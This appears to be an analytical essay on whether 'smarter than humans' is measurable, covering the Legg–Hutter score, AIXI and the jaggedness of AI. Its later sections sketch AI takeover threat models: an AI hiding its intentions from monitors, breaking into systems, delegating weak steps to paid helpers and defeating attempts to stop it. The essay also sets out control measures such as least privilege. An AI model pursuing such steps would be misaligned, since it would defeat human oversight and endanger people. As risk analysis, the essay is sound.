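Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. Σ adds up the results for all computable environments, and Υ is the agent's score.

The score ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random gets a low score. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, because chess has little weight in the sum and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that only records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score. They point out that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning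 algorithms.

### A toy case

Suppose there are only three tasks, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A human earns rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on them, and a machine earns 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The human's score is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.625. The machine's is 0.6875, so the machine is more intelligent on this measure.

However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language with built-in commands for handling lists can describe a list-sorting task in a few symbols, while a language without them needs many more. In the formal theory, choosing a language means choosing a "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose that a second reference machine gives the same three tasks complexities of 1, 4 and 5 bits.

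| Task | Human's reward | Machine's reward | Weight on first reference machine | Weight on second reference machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| **Human's score** | | | 0.625 | 0.494 |
| **Machine's score** | | | 0.6875 | 0.472 |

The human now ranks first, although neither does any task better or worse than before. Most of the machine's lead came from task C, which now has a quarter of its earlier weight.

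### AIXI, the top of the scale

AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. Hutter defined it some years before he and Legg derived the score from it. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight by the same rule, 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it increases the weight of hypotheses that predicted the observation and discards those that ruled it out. It then calculates the reward that each possible course of action would bring under each remaining hypothesis, averages these rewards by weight, and takes the action with the highest average. Suppose that AIXI has seen 2, 4, 6, 8, and that the shortest program for the fourth-degree formula, which gives 58 next, is 30 bits longer than the one for the even numbers. AIXI will then treat 10 as about a billion times more likely than 58.

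No agent gets more reward on average than AIXI, but AIXI does not do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks of each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note if he says yes and loses it if he says no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes every time, and in that round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might survive. The score therefore rewards choices that are good given what the agent could know, even though those choices lead to disaster in some environments.

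AIXI is incomputable, meaning that no computer program could carry out its calculations exactly. Finding an environment's Kolmogorov complexity requires knowing which of the shorter programs produce it, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. Nobody can therefore build AIXI or calculate the exact Legg–Hutter score of any agent, including a person. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in intelligence.

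Although AIXI is incomputable, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to its score. They use a version of the score in which later rewards count for less, so an agent could follow a table of AIXI's choices for a large enough number of turns and do anything afterwards. This is not a practical way to build an agent, because filling in the table requires already knowing what AIXI would do. Even with only two possible observations per turn, a table for 300 turns would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The proof does not establish how close a physical computer could come.

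Some philosophers would deny that a giant lookup table is intelligent, however well it performs. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care how an agent works inside as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. This seems the right attitude for the extinction argument, because a table that made the same choices as AIXI would be just as hard to stop.

### An absolute scale with human-relative thresholds

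Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use Legg and Hutter's score as a foundation for discussing AGI and ASI in a 2026 Google DeepMind report. The score represents intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the end. They put AGI some way along it, ASI a good deal further on, and "Universal AI", their name for the theoretical limit, beyond both. On this scale, it is meaningful to say that one general intelligence exceeds another even when both are far above people. Their purpose requires only that ASI be a long way above AGI, so they can leave the boundaries rough. They add that progress along the continuum could be smooth while the abilities of any actual system remained uneven.

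But Genewein and colleagues define AGI by comparison with the median person and ASI by comparison with large groups of experts, and they say that they do not use the Legg–Hutter score literally. A threshold set relative to people can in principle still be measured on an absolute scale, just as a doctor can define a fever as two degrees above a patient's normal temperature and measure it with an ordinary thermometer. The doctor can read the thermometer, but nobody knows the Legg–Hutter score of a median adult, let alone that of a research field. Genewein and colleagues describe measuring superhuman general intelligence with any finite benchmark as an unsolved problem. The comparison with people, rather than the score, lets a reader picture the machine they have in mind.

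### The choice of reference machine

The toy case shows the most serious objection to the score, which is that changing the reference machine can change the order of agents. Any reference machine can imitate any other with a translating program of fixed length, so switching between them changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. In the toy case, no complexity changes by more than 2 bits, which is negligible for a program a million bits long. But the score converts bits into weights, and 2 more bits divide a weight by four, which was enough to reverse the order. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the order can change, but they thought the effect was limited and expected it to be minor for highly intelligent machines that could handle many kinds of environment, provided that the reference machines were simple.

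Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score if nobody restricts it. A reference machine could give 99.9% of the total weight to a single environment, in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to no reward at all. An agent that takes the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and one that takes the other scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do. By choosing which action is rewarded, Leike and Hutter can give AIXI itself a score close to zero. They also prove that any computable agent, even one that never does anything, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

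The objection that nobody would choose such a reference machine is hard to make precise. Leike and Hutter agree that the ones in their proofs are unnatural, but no one has managed to say what a natural one is. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, which failed because the probabilities he was looking for do not exist. One could instead require a short translating program between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This requirement also may not exclude much, since the other environments in the example above share a thousandth of the weight, and their programs therefore need to be only about ten bits longer than before.

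Legg and Veness (2011) offer a different reply in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. If agents may practise on sample environments before the test, AIXI will do well on any reference machine, since it would learn, for example, which first action to avoid. They concede that the choice of reference machine still matters for more limited agents. Every AI that anyone can build is more limited than AIXI, so this reply works better for the top of the scale than for the range where people and real machines would fall.

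Another option is to reject the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and success at making decisions in many environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor. Anyone who takes this view needs another way to weight infinitely many environments, and the ranking of agents will depend on that choice too. The Legg–Hutter score is thus absolute in that its definition does not refer to people, but it is still relative to a reference machine, and no one has yet found a mathematical reason to prefer one machine over another.

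### From a definition to a test

Critics also object that a score nobody can calculate is useless. Legg and Hutter reply that they have offered a definition, which need not be a test. They compare it with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people check for many. If "random" were defined as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all.

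Legg and Veness built a test to match the definition. They generated short programs at random in a very simple programming language and treated each program as an environment. A program one bit longer is half as likely to be generated, so the random sampling supplied the weights and they did not have to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. They discarded programs that ran for too long and ran each of the others twice, swapping rewards and penalties the second time so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

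Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them in 10,000 environments each. In the longest trials, which lasted 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the expected order, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI, a rough approximation of AIXI, first. MC-AIXI did worse in shorter trials because it learned slowly. Its score rose when it was allowed to plan more thoroughly before each move. The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness made minor changes to the language, such as using more symbols.

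These results count against the claim that no practical test is possible. They are weaker evidence about the reference machine, which Legg and Veness call perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure. Legg and Veness tried only variations of one language. They took some comfort from this, since it meant they had not searched for a language that gave sensible results. Their agents were also very limited by present standards, and they tested no people.

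### Tasks of no human interest

Most computable environments do not resemble any task a person would want done. Legg and Veness inspected some of the environments in their own test, and many seemed "quite incomprehensible" once they reached about 30 symbols in length. They also mention a related test by other researchers in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. The environments in that test followed simple random patterns, which Legg and Veness suspect suit algorithms better than people. It seems more reasonable to conclude that the test left out most of what people are good at than that the algorithm was about as intelligent as a human being.

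Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could limit the score to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI, so they also mention simply giving such tasks more weight. Legg and Veness had the similar idea of designing a reference machine that resembled the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that realistic problems would have short programs. Both ideas would make the score more relevant, but they would also make it depend on people again. Under Genewein and colleagues' proposal, somebody would have to decide which tasks interest people, even though people would not be the comparison group. An AI's score could then change because human interests had changed.

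One can also defend the full range of tasks. A specialised program may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but as the set grows broader, AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually if both have learned from the same data. The strange environments test whether an agent can cope with something nobody prepared it for. That is a good reason to include them in a measure of general intelligence, but a weaker reason to use the same measure for danger, because an AI that tried to take control of the world would have to succeed only in this world.

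### Why the score does not locate the danger threshold

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine and could read off every AI's score, there would be no particular score at which AI became dangerous. In the toy case, let task C be breaking into well-defended computer networks, and suppose that this ability would decide whether any attempt to stop the AI succeeded. The machine in the table earns 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 and scores 0.6875 on the first reference machine. A second machine that earns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has the same score but is hopeless at breaking into networks. If the second machine became perfect at task A, its score would rise to 0.7375, making it more intelligent than the first by this measure, although it would still be less dangerous.

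The toy case understates the problem because it gives task C a weight of 1/8, and a real task of this kind would take far more than 3 bits to describe. At 20 bits, its weight would be less than a millionth, so going from complete failure to complete success at it would add less than 0.000001 points to an AI's score. A test that drew 10,000 programs at random would have only about a 1% chance of including any particular 20-bit program.

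This matters less at the very top of the scale. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Such an agent would probably have at least some of the abilities that the extinction argument requires. An extremely high score would therefore be good evidence of danger, but an agent with a much lower score could still be dangerous.

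The score also leaves out time. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment waits for the agent to act, so an agent that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that makes identical moves in a millisecond. They left time out deliberately because they do not consider efficiency part of intelligence. Bostrom's speed superintelligence would therefore score higher for its speed only if it used the extra thinking time to make better choices. Speed would matter in a real conflict, however, because people could act while the slow agent was still choosing its move but might not have time to respond to the fast one.

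A similar difficulty is that an agent's score doesn't show how much it already knows. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the right comparison is with a language model's design and training procedure, not with the finished model, which has already learned from an enormous amount of text. An agent could score very well because it learns quickly, yet know nothing about people, computers or weapons when first switched on. A trained model might learn much more slowly but already know enough to be dangerous. To find out which of the two is above the danger threshold, an evaluator would have to test them directly on the tasks that matter in a conflict with people.

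## The objection that intelligence has no single scale

Which of two agents ranks higher on the Legg–Hutter score depends on the weights used, and nobody has found a principled way to choose them. Some critics conclude that intelligence is not a single quantity. If they are right, "smarter than humans" does not mark a point on any scale, and it is unclear what people mean when they warn that AI will become dangerous once it passes that point.

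### No ladder of minds

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) disputes five assumptions that he finds behind the fear of superhuman AI. The first of his five "heresies" is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He objects to graphs like the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which run from a small animal at one end to a genius at the other, because they treat intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, and so make it easy to imagine a machine with more of it.

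Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. He knows of no evidence that a correct order exists. Zoologists measure different kinds of animal thinking in different ways and have no common measure. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks the ladder of intelligence is a myth, like the old ladder of evolution, which put people above cockroaches although the two have equally long lines of successful ancestors.

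*The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a fuller text published in The Technium on Kelly's website, lists some two dozen imaginable minds. One is like a human mind but answers faster. Another is slow and "dim but extremely wide", with a vast memory. It is hard to say which is smarter, or what to measure to find out.

Kelly also predicts that, because designers have to make trade-offs, a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expects AI to develop the same way, into hundreds of "extra-human" minds that each exceed people in some dimensions but never in all.

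Kelly's prediction that no machine will do everything better than people is hard to reconcile with the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. To make the prediction, he has to know what doing everything better would mean. He also describes each kind of thinking as a continuum, which allows comparisons along each one. His argument therefore counts against adding the dimensions together, but not against every comparison between a machine and a person. He concedes that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI is "greater than zero". He agrees with those who want to work on making AI friendly, though he compares the danger to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but should not govern everything else.

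### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider and reject what they call the linear model, on which AI advances along a single line from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. They find this model in Bostrom, who describes a machine that reaches the human baseline, later matches all of humanity combined, and finally attains "strong superintelligence", far beyond that.

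They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but they don't think anyone can turn it into a number. That would require dividing all thinking into types of task, deciding how much each type matters, measuring performance on each, and combining the results. Suppose one such procedure, which they call Model X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be another, Model Y, that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure. The Legg–Hutter score has a precise version of this problem, because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

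Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that IQ tests do not answer this objection. The tests measure general intelligence in people reasonably well because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, but they say this is, at best, a correlation within one species. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and this does not show that they have human-level general intelligence. Size is similar, in that height and weight correlate closely enough among people that "bigger" is rarely ambiguous. But a giraffe is taller than a hippopotamus and the hippopotamus is heavier, so neither is simply bigger until someone specifies the purpose of the comparison.

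Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask why people should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling. People cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and in most of the universe their plans would fail at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that faulting a self-driving car for playing chess badly would be as unfair as a dolphin faulting people for their poor echolocation.

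They use "strange intelligence" to describe minds whose strengths and weaknesses follow an unfamiliar pattern. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers fooled by altered images were responding consistently to features in the data that people cannot see. Such an error is therefore weak evidence that a system is stupid in general, just as falling for optical illusions is weak evidence that people are. Likewise, a high score on one kind of test is weak evidence of other abilities.

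Dominic Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that some people judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst, and that this choice seems closely linked to their overall view of what AI can do. If everyone agreed on a single scale, they could settle the disagreement by measuring AI on it.

None of this is especially reassuring. Schneider warns that AI may become superintelligent without ever resembling an ordinary person, so anyone who expects that stage first may be caught off guard.

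### A person and two machines

The table gives invented scores for a person and two machines in four domains. Scores in different rows can use different units, since only the order within each row matters.

| Domain | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 95 | 90 |
| Breaking into computers | 50 | 90 | 80 |
| Persuasion | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Coping with unfamiliar situations | 70 | 30 | 75 |

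Machine A beats the person in two domains and loses in two. If the scores are treated as comparable, a plain average puts Machine A ahead by 63.75 to 60. Counting the last domain twice, on the view that coping with the unfamiliar is the core of intelligence, puts the person ahead by 62 to 57. No fact about the person or the machine determines which average is right. Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about this case, and neither the person nor Machine A is more intelligent.

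Machine B beats the person in every domain, by 30, 30, 10 and 5 points, so it ranks above the person however the domains are weighted. This comparison doesn't require people to agree on a single scale of intelligence, or even require that one exists.

The main reply to the objection is that a machine could exceed people in all the relevant dimensions of intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has written widely on the risks of AI, makes this reply to Kelly in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He adds that such a machine would be smarter than a human even by Kelly's strict standards. Bostrom's graph may assume a single dimension, but his definition does not, because it requires superiority in "virtually all domains of interest".

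Under this reply, many pairs cannot be ranked, an arrangement mathematicians call a partial order. Machine B meets this standard for superintelligence, leaving aside the margin, and Machine A does not. But Machine A is better than Machine B at mathematics and at breaking into computers, so neither machine ranks above the other.

Without a single scale, there is also no single date on which AI becomes smarter than people. Suppose that machines overtake people in mathematics in year 1, in breaking into computers in year 2, in persuasion in year 6 and in coping with the unfamiliar in year 15, and that people never regain the lead. Machines then become smarter overall at some point between year 1, when they take their first lead, and year 15, when they lead in all four abilities. The exact date depends on how much weight each ability gets. Two forecasters who agree on all four dates but weight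 the abilities differently could therefore date the arrival of smarter-than-human AI a decade apart.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that predictions of exponentially growing intelligence have the same problem, because a graph of such growth needs a single quantity on its vertical axis. Good's argument doesn't need a single measure of intelligence, since it starts from one ability, designing machines. An explosion in that ability would be alarming even if no one could say how intelligence as a whole had changed.

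Some weighting still remains, because somebody has to write the list of domains. A domain called "mathematics" already combines proving theorems, estimating quantities and spotting errors. Splitting it into separate tasks avoids averaging within it, but then "virtually all" depends on how finely the domains are split. Suppose a machine beats people at 97 tasks out of 100. If a critic divides each of the remaining three into ten, the same machine beats people at 97 out of 127, or about 76%. This is a problem for anyone who wants to date the arrival of superintelligence. It matters less for recognising an extreme case, since a machine that lost to people only at remembering smells and catching softballs would exceed them in virtually all domains on any reasonable list.

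### Whether machines will stay jagged

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that Machine B will never exist. On this view, superiority in every ability is a coherent idea, but real AI will always resemble Machine A.

There is good evidence that AI's abilities have been uneven so far. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) points out that one skill in a person often predicts similar skills, but in AI it does not. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in the autumn of 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". She also describes a test in which researchers added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. Their size doesn't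 affect the total, which is 190. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when such details were added.

That result shows that the models of the time had uneven abilities, but not that later ones will fail in the same places. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a 2025 talk on AI policy, Helen Toner argues that AI capabilities will probably remain extremely uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths as long as human and AI architectures differ.

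Their reason supports the claim that machine abilities will be uneven better than the claim that people will remain better at some things. If Machine A gained 45 points in every domain, its scores would be 140, 135, 85 and 75. The gap between its best and worst scores would be the same, but it would now beat the person in every domain. A difference in architecture explains why a machine's abilities form an unfamiliar pattern, but not why the lowest of them should stay below the human level.

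A better argument that people will keep some strengths is that there are so many mental tasks. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying ahead of machines at each. People would then stay ahead at ten of them on average, and if the chances are independent, they would almost certainly stay ahead at one or more. Kelly's prediction that no single machine will do everything better could easily come true. But a machine that lost to people at ten of the 10,000 tasks would still beat them at 99.9%, which is consistent with the phrase "virtually all" in Bostrom's definition.

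The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks even this much is impossible. In an essay for The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017, he compares superintelligence with a "superorganism" that is fitter than every other organism in that organism's own environment. It would have to resist heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Such an animal can be defined but could never evolve, because adapting to one environment reduces fitness in others. Hoel thinks minds are under a similar constraint. His argument is inspired by the "no free lunch" theorems, but he doesn't rely on the proofs because he accepts that they give every possible problem equal weight.

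One of his readers replied that no such principle stops people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs are unavoidable only when a design is already as good as its materials allow. A bicycle maker working in steel has to choose between a lighter frame and a stronger one, but with a better material he can have both. Nobody has shown that the human brain is near the limit of what is possible.

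Hoel and Kelly also compare a general AI with specialised machines, but "smarter than humans" is a comparison with people. The trade-offs they describe imply that a general AI would lose to specialised machines, and it may well play worse chess than a dedicated chess program. But people are generalists too, and they lose to the same machines. A general AI could also run the chess program when it needed one. If machines as a class outperform people at every physical feat, as Kelly says, then whoever controls all the machines has all those abilities at once.

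Hoel has since added a note to his essay. He accepts that individual agents now do well at many tasks, and he expects to see human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime, but he still believes that true superintelligence is impossible. The concession weakens his case because much of his original evidence was that the AI systems of 2017 could each do only one thing.

### Winning without winning everywhere

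Russell doesn't think the extinction argument needs Machine B. He writes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, and the phrase "smarter than a chimpanzee" would be meaningless. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because people allow it. The same point holds for Kelly's squirrel, even if Russell is wrong about chimpanzees' memory. The squirrel is better than any person at remembering where the acorns are, but people can still cut down the wood it lives in.

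People gained control over other animals through language, planning and large-scale cooperation, without being better than them at everything. An AI might likewise take control from people without being better at everything, but only if it had the right strengths. The comparison doesn't show how large an advantage an AI would need over opponents who can anticipate the threat.

Jaggedness may also give people some protection. A takeover would probably take many steps, and one serious weakness could make it fail. An AI that succeeds 99% of the time at each step of a ten-step plan would complete the whole plan about 90% of the time. If its success rate at just one of those steps were 10%, it would complete the plan about 9% of the time.

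That calculation assumes that the AI has to carry out the tenth step itself. People have a poor sense of smell, so they bred dogs to track scents. Similarly, an AI that was bad at handling laboratory equipment could pay a technician, or choose a plan that didn't need a laboratory. So a weakness protects people only if the AI can neither avoid nor delegate the tasks it affects, or if the AI judges its own abilities too poorly to know when it needs help. The kiwi problems suggest that such poor self-judgment is a real possibility.

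A jagged AI can also be dangerous because of its weaknesses. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses an arms race in which governments hand military decisions to machines, and points out that an AI short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp intuitively. It cites the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks that an AI designed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. This danger arises once an AI seems competent enough for a government to rely on it, even if it could not defeat people in a contest.

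### Defining what nobody can conceive

The political scientist James Fearon raises a different difficulty in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence if it is by hypothesis something that people cannot currently conceive of, and he calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" "more of a placeholder than a definition". He suggests first asking what a superintelligence could not do, such as travel faster than light or foresee the result of a coin that a general tosses in private.

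Rendall and colleagues write that Fearon "seems" to use this point to discount the threat. They reply that what is hard to conceive of need not be improbable, since viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They are correct, but Fearon doesn't clearly argue that the threat is improbable because it is hard to conceive of. His chapter is about whether AI would allow one country to overcome another's nuclear deterrent. He says he has no considered views on the separate problem of AIs that threaten security as agents in their own right, which is the problem the extinction argument is about.

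Fearon's objection is only partly right as a point about definitions. People can often define a machine by its results without being able to imagine how it works. In 1950, anyone could have defined a program that beats the world chess champion, but nobody could have described how it would play. Genewein and colleagues define ASI this way, by requiring it to outperform tens of thousands of experts. A phrase such as "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is much closer to a placeholder because it specifies neither a domain nor a result.

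Fearon shows what can happen when people use "superintelligence" as a placeholder. He compares the debate to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. A country could stop an AI from taking over its nuclear command system through computer networks by disconnecting the system from outside networks. Somebody can then propose that the AI brainwashes or blackmails the staff, or builds a perfect missile shield. The country could get around the shield by smuggling bombs into its enemy's territory, but then somebody will propose that the AI detects all smuggling. If "superintelligence" means a machine with whatever abilities it takes to win, no defence can work, and people learn nothing about any machine that an engineer might build.

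A definition of superintelligence can avoid this objection by naming specific abilities. For example, to disarm a country with a well-protected nuclear arsenal, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, with no chance to rehearse. Submarine officers and engineers can argue about whether an AI could do this, and they don't need to decide whether it is smarter than a human being.

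## Whether danger depends on an advantage over people or on a fixed level of ability

Destroying a well-protected nuclear arsenal is a contest, a task whose outcome depends on the ability of opponents. It is hard largely because the arsenal's owners work to keep it hard. When their enemies get better at finding submarines, for example, navies build quieter ones. Proving a theorem is also hard, but it is a fixed task, one whose difficulty does not depend on an opponent. An argument good enough to prove the theorem in 1950 would still prove it today.

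If an AI had to win contests against people to cause human extinction, it would need an advantage over them, and the ability required would rise as people became more capable. If it only had to complete tasks of fixed difficulty, it would be dangerous once it reached a certain level of ability, however capable people had become. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about which of these an AI would have to do, although the people who disagree seldom put it this way.

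### Which steps have an opponent

Extinction would take many steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists them for disasters that spread: an AI fails or somebody misuses it, the effects reach the real world and spread, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step needs its own evidence. People live in widely separated places and in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone.

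The table sorts some steps that an AI acting on its own might have to take.

| Step | What makes it hard | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Work out a technical design | physics and engineering | fixed task |
| Hide its intentions | people who monitor it | contest |
| Get into well-defended computer systems | security staff and their tools | mostly a contest |
| Obtain money, equipment and helpers | competitors and wary people | mostly a contest |
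| Run power stations and chip factories without people | physics and engineering | fixed task |
| Defeat attempts to stop it | governments, armies and other AIs | contest |
| Keep survivors from recovering | distance, numbers and the survivors' own efforts | both |

Whether a step is a fixed task or a contest often depends on how much time opponents have to respond. Finding a flaw in a particular version of a program is a fixed task, because that version's flaws don't change. But the program's owners can find and repair the same flaws, so keeping a way in for a year is a contest. An attack that nobody notices until it is over is close to a fixed task, even if the victims could have resisted strongly with a week's warning.

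People can also add an opponent to a task that has none. For example, governments can control who buys dangerous materials and investigate anyone who tries to get round the controls. The chemistry is no harder, so working out the design is still a fixed task, but the project as a whole becomes a contest with the people who enforce the controls.

People can also lose control to AI without being attacked. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI until people no longer have a realistic way of taking them back. For this to happen, the AI only has to be better value than the people who would otherwise do the work. This threshold is also relative to people, but to employees rather than defenders, and a small advantage in quality or cost might be enough.

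### A toy model

Chess ratings put numbers on the distinction. Under the usual formula, a player's expected result depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Let *a* be the AI's rating and *h* the rating of the human defenders. Ignoring draws, the AI's chance of winning is:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((h − a)/400))

If the AI is 200 points below the defenders, the exponent is 200/400 = 0.5. Since 10^0.5 is about 3.16, the AI's chance is 1/4.16, or about 24%.

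For a fixed task, a difficulty *d* takes the place of *h*. Chess websites similarly give each puzzle a rating and count an attempt as a game, which the player wins by solving the puzzle. Suppose the AI also starts 200 points below the task's difficulty, so its chance there is 24% as well.

| Change from the start | Contest | Fixed task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 24% |
| AI and defenders both gain 200 points | 24% | 50% |
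| Only the AI gains 200 points | 50% | 50% |
| Only the defenders gain 200 points | 9% | 24% |

When both sides improve equally, the odds of winning the contest stay the same, but the chance of succeeding at the fixed task rises to 50%. These figures illustrate the distinction and are not estimates for any actual AI. The model also gives each side a single rating, which is reasonable for one kind of contest, such as chess, but not for ability in general.

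A plan can include both kinds of task. Suppose it requires success in one contest and one fixed task, and the results are independent. Its chance of success is about 6% at the start and 12% after both sides have gained 200 points. If both sides keep improving equally, it never exceeds 24%, because that is the chance of winning the contest, which doesn't get any easier. A single unavoidable contest can therefore keep a plan unlikely to succeed even after every fixed task in it has become trivial. Someone can accept that fixed tasks matter and still think that danger depends on relative advantage, if they think every route to extinction includes at least one serious contest.

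Defenders who only keep pace with AI can still lose eventually, however, because a constant chance of losing each contest adds up over repeated attempts. If different AIs made ten independent attempts, each with a 24% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 94%. To keep that chance down to 1%, the defenders would need a lead of about 1,200 points instead of 200. Real attempts would not be independent, since people would learn from the early ones if they noticed and survived them.

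### The case for relative advantage

If an AI's takeover would depend on outwitting people, its danger seems to depend on how capable those people are, including what tools they have to resist it at the time. An ordinary laptop could break many of the ciphers that armies used in 1940. It would have been a decisive weapon then, but no government fears it now because ciphers have improved.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that what matters about AI is power, not intelligence. By power they mean the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but accumulated knowledge, tools and technology let them alter the planet's climate. Modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no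 technology.

AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think there is a useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. In the toy model, *h* would then rise with *a*. They allow for exceptions where speed is decisive, such as chess, but they expect few of these among real-world tasks and do not count forecasting or persuasion as exceptions. When a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system.

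Narayanan and Kapoor divide the worry about superintelligence into two causal steps, from increasing capability to increasing power, and from increasing power to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but not that power has to follow. They say that people who fear superintelligence see no hope of blocking the step from capability to power, and so rely on alignment, which means giving an AI goals that do not conflict with human interests, so that its power would do no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from acquiring the power. They propose audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and the rule of "least privilege" from computer security, which gives each program only the access its job requires. Suppose that two companies use the same brilliant AI to draft contracts, and one of them also lets it make payments from the company's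 account. The AI is equally capable in both companies, but it has more power in the one that lets it make payments. In a podcast episode summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor likewise argues that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can exert power in the real world.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate intelligence from effective power, which they think depends on autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination as well. They describe the problem as a gap:

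G = C_AI − C_control

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences. C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The two have no common unit, so the formula is only shorthand. This account of danger is also relative, but it compares AI with the quality of human safeguards rather than with human intelligence. The paper adds that a gap can be unsafe even if it is not widening, which agrees with the arithmetic of repeated attempts.

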